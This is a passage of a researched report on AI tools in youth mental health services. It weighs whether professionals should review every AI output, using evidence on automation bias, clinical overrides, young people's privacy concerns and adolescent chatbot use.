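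A person should also decide what happens after a disclosure. An automatic message to the parents could warn an abuser, and an automatic report to child protection could put a family through an investigation because software misread a joke. The decision can't wait for a weekly meeting, so the service needs somebody on duty whenever the chatbot is available.

### Symptoms change, but records last

Fear of sleeping alone is common at 5 and unusual at 15. A model can account for this difference if its developers had enough data on children of each age, but many did not. A professional can also consider that two 13-year-olds may be at very different stages of development, and that one of them may have just moved to a new country.

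Details like these can disappear before anyone assesses them. Sezgin and Boch warn that note-writing tools may leave out a child's psychosocial context, such as what is happening in the family. They suggest note templates with fixed sections for the family's concerns and the child's developmental goals. A therapist can then see at once if either section is empty.

A label can also outlast the problem it describes. Firth and colleagues held workshops about a tool that would analyse five minutes of a parent talking about their child and measure the parent's warmth and negativity, which help to predict the child's later mental health. In one of the workshop stories, a young mother has to disclose her childhood risk score to apply for a job. Parents and young people both worried that a prediction could become self-fulfilling, and the young people also worried that it might lead parents to treat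 a child differently.

These fears are reasonable, but the workshops did not measure whether either happens. A prediction could also help if it led parents to get support earlier. Some of the German teenagers wanted a right not to know, because a person could spend years worrying about an illness that never comes. In the Mia workshops, some participants thought a forecast of decline could make people give up on the service, but most thought hiding it would be worse.

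Reviewing each score when the model produces it does not solve this problem. A psychologist could rightly approve a score when a girl is 13, and it could still be in her record when she is 20. The 15-year-old's low score covers only the next six months, but a busy clinician who finds it two years later may still be reassured by the word "low", even though the score is no longer a guide to her current risk. A service can prevent this by giving every score an expiry date, limiting who can see old scores and requiring a new assessment before anyone relies on them.

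### The relationship with a therapist

People often argue that therapy depends on a human relationship. Researchers study this relationship as the therapeutic alliance, which consists of the bond between therapist and client and their cooperation on the tasks and goals of treatment.

In young people, the link between therapeutic alliance and outcome is real but modest. *What builds the bond?* cites a meta-analysis of 99 studies by Roest and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.17 between a child's alliance with the therapist and how well the child did afterwards. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 3%. The link was strongest for children with externalising problems such as aggression. *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* found a similar correlation of 0.18 across 20 samples (95% confidence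 interval 0.10 to 0.27).

The link between alliance and outcome is stronger in psychotherapy as a whole. A meta-analysis of 295 studies, cited in *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder*, found a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. This does not show that a good alliance causes recovery, since a patient who already feels better may also like her therapist more. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations with a statistical method called instrumental variable analysis, and they still found the link. The first few sessions may matter most, since an early alliance predicts the outcome better than one measured later, according to *Reflective functioning skills mediating the relationship between attachment security and therapeutic alliance*.

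These findings support giving a young person time with a therapist, especially at the start. They provide little evidence on whether a psychologist should approve every score, because a young person forms no alliance with someone who signs off their results in another room. The approvals could even do harm if they take time the psychologist would otherwise spend with patients.

Some evidence also suggests that young people can improve without a human therapist. In the trials that Orygen reviewed, chatbots reduced symptoms about as much as alternative treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy delivered by a person. But only four studies made that comparison for depression and two for anxiety, and many of the reviewed trials excluded young people with a diagnosis or severe symptoms. A chatbot may be enough for a student with mild anxiety, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a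 girl who has stopped going to school.

AI can also affect a young person's relationship with a human therapist. Participants in the Mia workshops worried that a chatbot and a clinician might give conflicting advice, which would make both harder to trust. A therapist can address such conflicts if she can see what the chatbot has recommended, even if she did not approve it in advance. One younger adolescent in Germany would have less confidence in a doctor who relied only on information from AI and no longer on his own knowledge.

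### What young people say about human review

Five studies and consultations asked young people directly for their views. All used discussions or interviews with small groups, so they show the range of views better than how common each one is.

| Source | Young people | What they discussed | What they wanted from professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulsen and colleagues | 32 people aged 18–30, in nine online workshops | Mia, a prototype chatbot for youth mental health services | Support from clinicians who can see summaries and risk warnings, but not private chats |
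| Orygen | 11 youth advisers aged 18–25 | AI tools for mental health support | Advice on safe use, and the option of having a clinician review their chats |
| Ding and Barbic | 12 service users aged 18–24, in individual interviews | Possible uses of AI at Foundry | Human empathy, above all in a crisis |
| Reinhart and colleagues | 58 people aged 8–17, in focus groups | Apps that assess development or monitor chronic illness | Checks on what the AI finds, and the final decision |
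| Firth and colleagues | 12 people aged 13–18, in workshops | A tool that analyses parents' speech | Assessment by a doctor |

None of these groups wanted AI to replace professionals. Many participants were happy to use it in other ways, such as to find a service, understand a treatment or avoid repeating their history to each new clinician. One young person at Foundry liked the idea of AI finding a nearby centre but was "very against the idea of AI being my counsellor".

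Only the German groups clearly asked for a person to check everything the software produces, which is different from wanting help from a person. They said a health professional should verify AI diagnoses. They were discussing physical as well as mental health, and the moderators were doctors from the hospital that ran the study, which may have made the participants more polite about doctors. Some of the older teenagers said they would trust AI more than a doctor if they were still unsure after the doctor's answer.

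None of the three sources about AI in youth mental health services included minors. Ding and Barbic excluded anyone under 16 because they would have needed a parent's consent, and their youngest participant was 18. The average age of the Mia participants who answered a survey was 25. The researchers were also testing a chatbot they had developed themselves. So this research largely leaves out 13- and 14-year-olds in treatment, who have the most to say about telling parents.

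Participants in the Mia workshops wanted clinicians and clients to be open with each other. Several thought that if clinicians had their own view of a client's information, the client should see it too. But participants accepted that clinical standards, as well as users' preferences, should determine how a chatbot responds to signs of danger.

### When a human reader puts young people off

Some young people tell a machine things because it is not a person. A Foundry user whom Ding and Barbic call July found it hard to trust anyone and saw an advantage in AI because "it's not a person who will know my struggle". July also asked whether the messages would stay private or go "through some counselors I don't know". If a professional read every chat, July would lose the main reason to use the chatbot.

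In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study that interviewed adolescents about self-injury, some participants said they turned to AI partly because they worried about confidentiality. The researchers had not planned to ask about AI and began only after several adolescents brought it up. Orygen interviewed six advisers with experience of mental ill-health. Three had used AI before seeking professional help or would do so, and two had used it instead of professional help or would do so.

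Young people who don't want a clinic to read their messages can use a general-purpose chatbot instead. According to eMHIC's *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health*, 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 in a nationally representative study had used generative AI for emotional support. If a service reads everything its patients write, some may take their worst problems to a chatbot, where no professional will see them.

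This could make full review less protective than it seems. Suppose 100 teenagers who harm themselves use a clinic's chatbot. If they know a professional reads every chat, 30 mention the self-harm, and the professional learns about all 30. If they know a professional reads only the chats that software flags, 60 mention it. Software that recognises 70% of those disclosures would bring 42 teenagers to the professional's attention and miss 18.

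These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If 50 of the teenagers were still willing to mention self-harm when a person reads every message, full review would find more of them than the flags do. None of the five studies in the table measured how much disclosure falls under full review, so a service can't assume either arrangement is safer.

Some young people also object to getting only an automatic response after a disclosure. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* asked about using AI in Caring Contacts, which are short supportive messages intended to help prevent suicide. One participant had seen surveys that gave a phone number to call after an answer about suicidal thoughts, and found this unhelpful because it felt automated. Another said that AI posing as a human would make a person feel more alone. These comments support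 having a person respond to serious disclosures and saying clearly which messages come from software.

A service should explain its rules before a young person starts typing. In a British study, people aged 14 to 18 wanted chatbots to be clear about their privacy arrangements and the limits on them, according to the scoping review *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth*. Of the 39 studies in that review, 35 did not address ethical issues such as confidentiality.

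If the girl's clinic offered her a chatbot, her therapist could tell her that nobody will read her chats unless she shares them or the software flags possible danger. The therapist could also explain that she would normally talk to the girl before contacting her parents, and that she can't keep abuse or an immediate risk to life secret. The girl might then leave some things out. But if she learned the rules only after a message had reached her parents, she might stop confiding in her therapist as well.

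## Does professional review catch the system's mistakes?

Professionals who review a system's output catch some of its mistakes and miss many others. In several experiments, wrong advice from software made clinicians, including psychiatrists and doctors trained in AI, less accurate. But workers at an American child-protection hotline noticed many wrong risk scores, probably in part because they could see the information behind each case. Whether a psychologist's signature protects the 15-year-old girl therefore depends on how her service sets up the review.

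### How a reviewer can fail

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. The psychologist makes an error of commission if he reads about the friend's worry but still confirms "routine" because the score is low. He makes an error of omission if he never opens the form because he received no alert. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained this bias as a problem of attention. On a busy morning, the psychologist may give less attention to whatever the software seems to have covered.

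The psychologist could also dismiss good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Suppose the model correctly rates a boy's referral as urgent. The psychologist has just seen it give the same rating to two children who turned out to be safe, so he changes the boy's category to routine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that research on automation bias mostly concerns tasks with a knowable answer, such as a diagnosis, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. A self-harm score is a forecast, so a triage team may be as likely to ignore the model as to follow it.

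Alert fatigue sets in when software raises so many alarms that people stop reading them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings in prescribing systems. Many of those overrides were correct, which is how clinicians form the habit of dismissing warnings. If only one in 15 of the model's "high risk" flags is right, as in the largest American study of young patients, the psychologist will learn from experience that most flags are false alarms.

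Loss of skill takes longer to show. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. A psychologist who sees the AI's suggested category before reading each referral could likewise get worse at spotting a worrying last line, and a new colleague might never learn to spot one.

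People can also start making a system's particular errors themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* builds on experiments in which people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. Warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually test automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional adult patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had made up and attributed to a machine-learning model. One in three recommendations was wrong. Specialists had rated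 each drug for each patient, and a choice could score 0, 0.5 or 1 based on those ratings.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients who had suddenly developed serious breathing problems. Some of the AI advice they received came from deliberately biased models, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

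Newer trials use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

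| Experiment | Measure | With no advice or correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Quality of drug choice, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 with none, 0.38 with correct advice | 0.30 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | 73% with none | About 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct mammogram ratings | About 80% to 82% with correct advice | 20% for inexperienced readers, 46% for very experienced ones |
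| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 85% with correct advice | 73%, with errors in half of the cases |

The Pakistani result probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six patients. If the errors affected only the three patients they concerned, the difference for those three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because it had no group without AI, or how much the training helped, because every physician received it.

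Experience helped the radiologists, though the most experienced still lost more than a third of their accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar trend for ear infections. Wrong advice misled medical students most, and doctors with at least 11 years of experience were the only group it did not mislead on balance. Those doctors were also the least likely to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

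In these experiments, roughly a third to a half of the advice was wrong. A clinic would probably soon stop using a tool that made so many errors, so the results are better evidence of how clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion than of how many patients would be harmed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence also comes from written cases. The girl's psychologist works from a written form too, but he can follow up by phone.

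Clinicians' opinions of a tool do not reliably predict how they will use it. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The article contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall but relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

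### Why explanations often fail to help

In several experiments, explanations did not help reviewers see that a recommendation rested on a mistake. Jacobs and colleagues found the lowest scores of all, 0.26, when a wrong recommendation came with a short list of the items in the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which part of an X-ray had influenced the model. This might have revealed that a biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but it did not significantly reduce the harm.

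References to medical literature can mislead too. In the preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians wrote down their own answers, read the AI's answers and sources, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% as they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

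The physicians resisted wrong advice well only if they thought the sources did not support it. When a physician had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, those who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Still, a triage tool that quotes a guideline next to "routine" could make a wrong category harder to reject.

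### Evidence from children's services

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, tested automation bias in clinicians who work with children. The participants were 21 doctors and trainees, about half of whom had completed their medical training. Each read the records of four real children, two with AI help and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism assessment. The AI underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion, which was wrong for two of the eight children in the study.

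The participants made the right decision 57% of the time with the AI and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI, they were right in 62.5% of cases when it was correct and 40% when it was wrong. The trainees made the wrong decision every time the AI was wrong, but there were only four such cases. The fully trained participants were right in four out of six such cases. They did slightly worse when the AI was correct, getting nine out of 16 right, which the researchers see as a sign of too much scepticism.

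Only ten decisions in the study involved wrong advice, so a larger study could easily produce very different percentages. The children about whom the AI was wrong may also have been harder to assess. For one of them, participants did about as well with the AI (right in two of six cases) as without it (three of six). The participants' confidence is a clearer warning. They were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so a service can't rely on them to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

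De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Much like triage, the hotline's workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from hundreds of items in public records. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

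A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some scores. The researchers recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with what the workers had seen and done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Running such a study as a planned experiment would be unethical, because it would require deliberately showing workers wrong scores for children who may be in danger.

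The workers often acted on the true level of risk. Of the cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported their choices, since the county later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, but in only 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the label for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Some of that difference reflects good judgement.

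Several conditions probably helped the workers. They heard the call, and they could open the same public records as the model, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers could not test which of these conditions mattered, and they ask whether people who join when a tool is already in use would do as well. Many of the faults were small, and the "correct" score was itself only a prediction.

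### Would the model do better alone?

A reviewer can also change a suggestion that was right. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl examined about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule tried to predict the same outcomes. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) focused on mental health professionals and found that rules were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous comparisons. One possible reason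 is that a rule gives the same fact the same weight every time, which a tired psychologist may not do.

Overrides can lower accuracy. Suppose a model chooses correctly between "urgent" and "routine" for 80 of 100 referrals, and a psychologist overrides 20 of its choices. If the model is wrong in eight of those 20, the psychologist corrects eight mistakes and creates 12, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. With two categories, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

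Youth justice services have tested professional review with a structured questionnaire that predicts reoffending, not with AI. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found that staff in Québec overrode the risk level of 32.5% of 597 young people, nearly always upwards, and that this did not improve prediction. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) found overrides for 10.8% of 1,259 young people. For those whose risk level was overridden, the tool predicted reoffending no better than chance. In an earlier study by Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir (2016), probation officers used overrides only to raise the risk level.

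These results do not prove that the staff judged badly. The staff may have overridden the tool for the young people it worked worst for, or in close cases that nobody could predict well. Closer supervision after an upward override may also have prevented some offences, which would make a correct override look wrong.

Defenders of clinical judgement can also object that accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Moving a safe child up the waiting list makes other children wait somewhat longer, but leaving a girl who is harming herself to wait 12 weeks could be far worse. A service could therefore reasonably accept upward overrides even if most prove unnecessary, as long as it has enough appointments.

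A score is also only one part of a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline workers may trust a score as an estimate of risk and still have good reason not to follow it, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The average advantage of rules is weak evidence of how well a model will work in a service that has not tested it on its own patients.

Meehl himself allowed for one kind of override. A rule might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. What the friend has seen could also justify an override, because it would be highly relevant and the model does not have it. The risk is that clinicians give ordinary details the same weight. A psychologist who overrides the model because "she sounds like someone I treated last year" is probably not improving the prediction much.

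### Do people and AI work better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, a person working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but where the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

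Jacobs and colleagues found an extreme case of this. Clinicians would have scored 0.67 if they had followed every recommendation, but they scored 0.36 with the advice, the same as without it. Those who said they knew machine learning extremely well chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they did not know it at all. So familiarity with AI may encourage people to ignore its advice, whether it is right or wrong.

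The first trials of language models had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls sobering for supporters of collaboration between people and AI.

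Later studies suggest that AI helps clinicians diagnose, but not that clinicians improve on the AI's own answers. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on several diagnostic measures, although the results varied and many studies had weaknesses. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, AI also improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

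Those trials used complete written cases with an agreed answer. The girl's referral is incomplete, and the psychologist can help most by finding out more. The trials give reason to doubt that he improves on a good model by rereading the same form, but they don't test what he could learn by calling her school.

### When review makes a flawed tool look safe

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the promise of this oversight makes governments more willing to adopt unreliable or unjust tools, and lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to the reviewer.

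His objection would apply to a service that bought the Welsh model described earlier despite its failure to identify Black children with a recorded problem. A psychologist who reviewed referrals one at a time would not see this pattern, yet the service might cite that review to justify using the model. The psychologist's approval would make it easier to adopt a tool that the service should have rejected.

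Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task before they use it, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as the policy proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Without that evidence, the agency should not adopt the tool.

The Allegheny study partly answers Green, because reviewers there caught errors that full automation would have let through. But Green objects to assuming that review works, rather than claiming that it never does, and few of the laws that require professional approval also require evidence that it catches errors. A CAMHS team could meet his standard on a small scale by having its staff review a triage tool's output on old referrals, including some the tool puts in the wrong category, and counting how many of the errors they notice.

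### What could make review more than a signature

The psychologist should record his own category before he sees the model's, though this does not prevent automation bias. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues wrote down their answers first, but where the AI was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first committed to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with an AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

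Recording the psychologist's view before he sees the model's score is useful mainly because it shows how the score affects his decisions. If he chose "urgent" and changed it to "routine" after seeing the score, the service can ask why. Making the first judgment himself also keeps him in practice. This adds little work in a team that already reads every form, but the service loses any time it hoped to save.

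He also needs to see the original referral, not only the software's own explanation. The hotline workers saw no explanation of the score, but they could look up the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that a list of the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the records. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI when it is harder to check. The triage screen could open with the full form and show any summary below it.

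More detailed records of a model's steps can help explain errors afterwards. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system for emergency medicine that logs the probability it gives to every option. In four cases the system gave a high probability to a wrong option, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. They did not test whether a busy doctor would have noticed any of the errors in time.

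*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial that directly supports showing uncertainty. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six patients, and the recommendations for three of those patients contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is in general, along with a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

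The trial tested the two signals together, so it does not show which one helped. In the girl's case, a traffic light might also be green for the wrong reason. If nobody wrote down what the friend saw, three more models given the same form would lack that information too. A triage tool could instead show what is missing, for example "no information on self-harm", rather than reporting "low risk" with a confidence figure.

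Professional review only works if the psychologist has time for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. Careful review can also take longer than working without AI. In a trial of GPT-4 described by *AI Consilium*, physicians who used it made better decisions about patient care but needed more time. A service that introduces a tool to double the number of referrals handled per hour should therefore expect worse review.

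Overseers also need training and authority. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) write in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals need to start training staff now to meet the AI Act's requirements for overseers. Only 26% of the hospital representatives in a survey they cite felt ready for the Act. Authority also means that overriding the system should take no more effort than approving its answer. If "confirm" takes one click and "override" needs a written reason and a manager's agreement, the design pushes the psychologist towards the software's answer. The hotline workers overcame such a barrier fairly often, but the service could avoid it by asking for a one-line reason for either choice.

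Planted errors can measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener which ones were fake. A triage system could occasionally show a wrong category and reveal the error as soon as the psychologist signs, before anything reaches the family. If the psychologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year, the detection rate is 60%, although with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

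The evidence that planted errors would also improve detection is indirect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reading referrals works in a similar way, reviewers will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves and errors become rarer. Planted errors would make errors more common in the referrals, which might help reviewers catch the real ones. Staff should be told that the tests exist, because discovering one unexpectedly could destroy their trust in the system.

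The service should audit agreements as well as overrides. Overrides are easier to spot and study, but harmful errors often occur in cases where the psychologist agreed with the model. Each month, a colleague could triage a random sample of these cases without seeing the model's score or the psychologist's decision, and the team could later check what happened to those young people. For overrides, the team should record whether the psychologist had information the model lacked or only weighed the same facts differently. If the first kind of override is usually right and the second usually wrong, the psychologist can adjust his use of overrides.

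The guide *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* also recommends recording how AI influences decisions and auditing its accuracy and fairness, though this is expert advice and not a tested programme. The records matter because it is hard to judge the quality of a review procedure from its description. For example, Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and insights*, describe an AI triage system for adult psychiatric patients in Kingston, Ontario, in which a psychiatrist reviewed and confirmed every recommendation. Whether this review made patients safer depends on how often the psychiatrist disagreed with the system and which of the two judgements was correct.

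### Warning signs in the records

Near-total agreement between the psychologist and the model is a warning sign when the model is known to make mistakes. Suppose an audit finds that a triage model suggests the wrong category for 15 of every 100 referrals. If the psychologist overrides only one in 100, at least 14 errors go uncorrected. The same agreement rate would be less worrying for a model that is wrong once in 100 referrals, so a service can't interpret the rate without measuring the model's accuracy separately.

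Review times are simpler to interpret. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 600-word referral takes about two and a half minutes. If the median time between opening a referral and signing it is 20 seconds, at least half the forms are being signed without being read in full, unless staff read them beforehand in another system. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that its software had marked for rejection. Cigna disputed the account. Rejections made this way would still satisfy many rules on human review, because a doctor approved each one.

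Other signs appear only when someone compares reviews. A psychologist may spend five minutes on a referral at 9 a.m. and 30 seconds on one at 5 p.m. One colleague may override a fifth of the suggestions and another none, although the software assigns their referrals at random. A new version of the model may rate many more children as low risk, and the team's decisions may shift to match within a week. The children won't have changed that quickly, so either the old version was wrong and nobody noticed, or the new version is wrong.

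## Must a professional review every output, or is supervising the system enough?

Careful review takes time, and few youth mental health services have professionals to spare. If a psychologist must read everything an AI tool produces, her time limits how many young people the tool can help. Alternatively, professionals can supervise the system as a whole. They set its limits, read the outputs most likely to do harm and a sample of the rest, and correct the system when they find a problem. Most outputs then reach young people without a professional reading them first.

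### The argument from access

Many young people who need care do not get it. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) cites national figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* describes a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. Among those who suspected they had a mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, 71% were getting no professional help, as were 53% of those with a diagnosis.

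A chatbot can't answer a young person at midnight if a professional has to approve each reply first. Having a professional read every conversation afterwards also limits how many young people can use it. Suppose a clinic's psychologist has ten hours a week for this and takes five minutes to read each conversation. She can read 120 a week. If each user has three conversations a week, the clinic can offer the chatbot to only 40 young people, even if 400 are on its waiting list.

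The other 360 can still use ChatGPT, which the clinic's clinicians don't supervise. Opponents of universal review therefore compare a lightly supervised tool with an unsupervised one, or with no help at all, rather than with a therapist. They can also argue that reviewers miss many errors anyway, especially rare ones.

This argument depends on the tool doing some good, which is uncertain. It also applies mainly to chatbots and monitoring software, which produce far more output than anyone now reads, and much less to triage, where a team already reads every referral.

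### How many young people already use chatbots

Two American surveys by largely the same researchers suggest that more young people are asking generative AI for advice or help when they feel sad, angry or nervous. In the first, 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had done so. In the second, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the figure was 19.2%.

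Reports differ on how much young people's use of AI for mental health help has risen. The Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* reports a 60% rise, which comes from comparing the rounded fractions, one in eight and one in five. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary by one of the researchers, reports "more than a 40% increase". The original percentages give a rise of 6.1 percentage points, or 47%. The Gazette also reports 1,727 participants, but that is how many people were invited to the second survey; 1,009 answered.

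Even the 47% increase is uncertain. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance could move the difference by at least three percentage points either way, and the researchers changed the wording slightly between surveys. The share of all respondents who asked for such advice at least monthly did not grow. It was 8.6% in the first survey (65.5% of users) and 8.2% in the second (42.8% of users). Most of the increase may therefore be people who had tried it once or twice.

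Results differ much more between English surveys. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of pupils had used AI for mental health support in the past year, about a ninth of the Youth Endowment Fund's figure.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Ever asking generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
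| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asking an AI chatbot for mental health advice, such as when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 English pupils, mainly aged 11–18, February–May 2025 | Choosing AI from a list of kinds of mental health support used in the past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Using an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |

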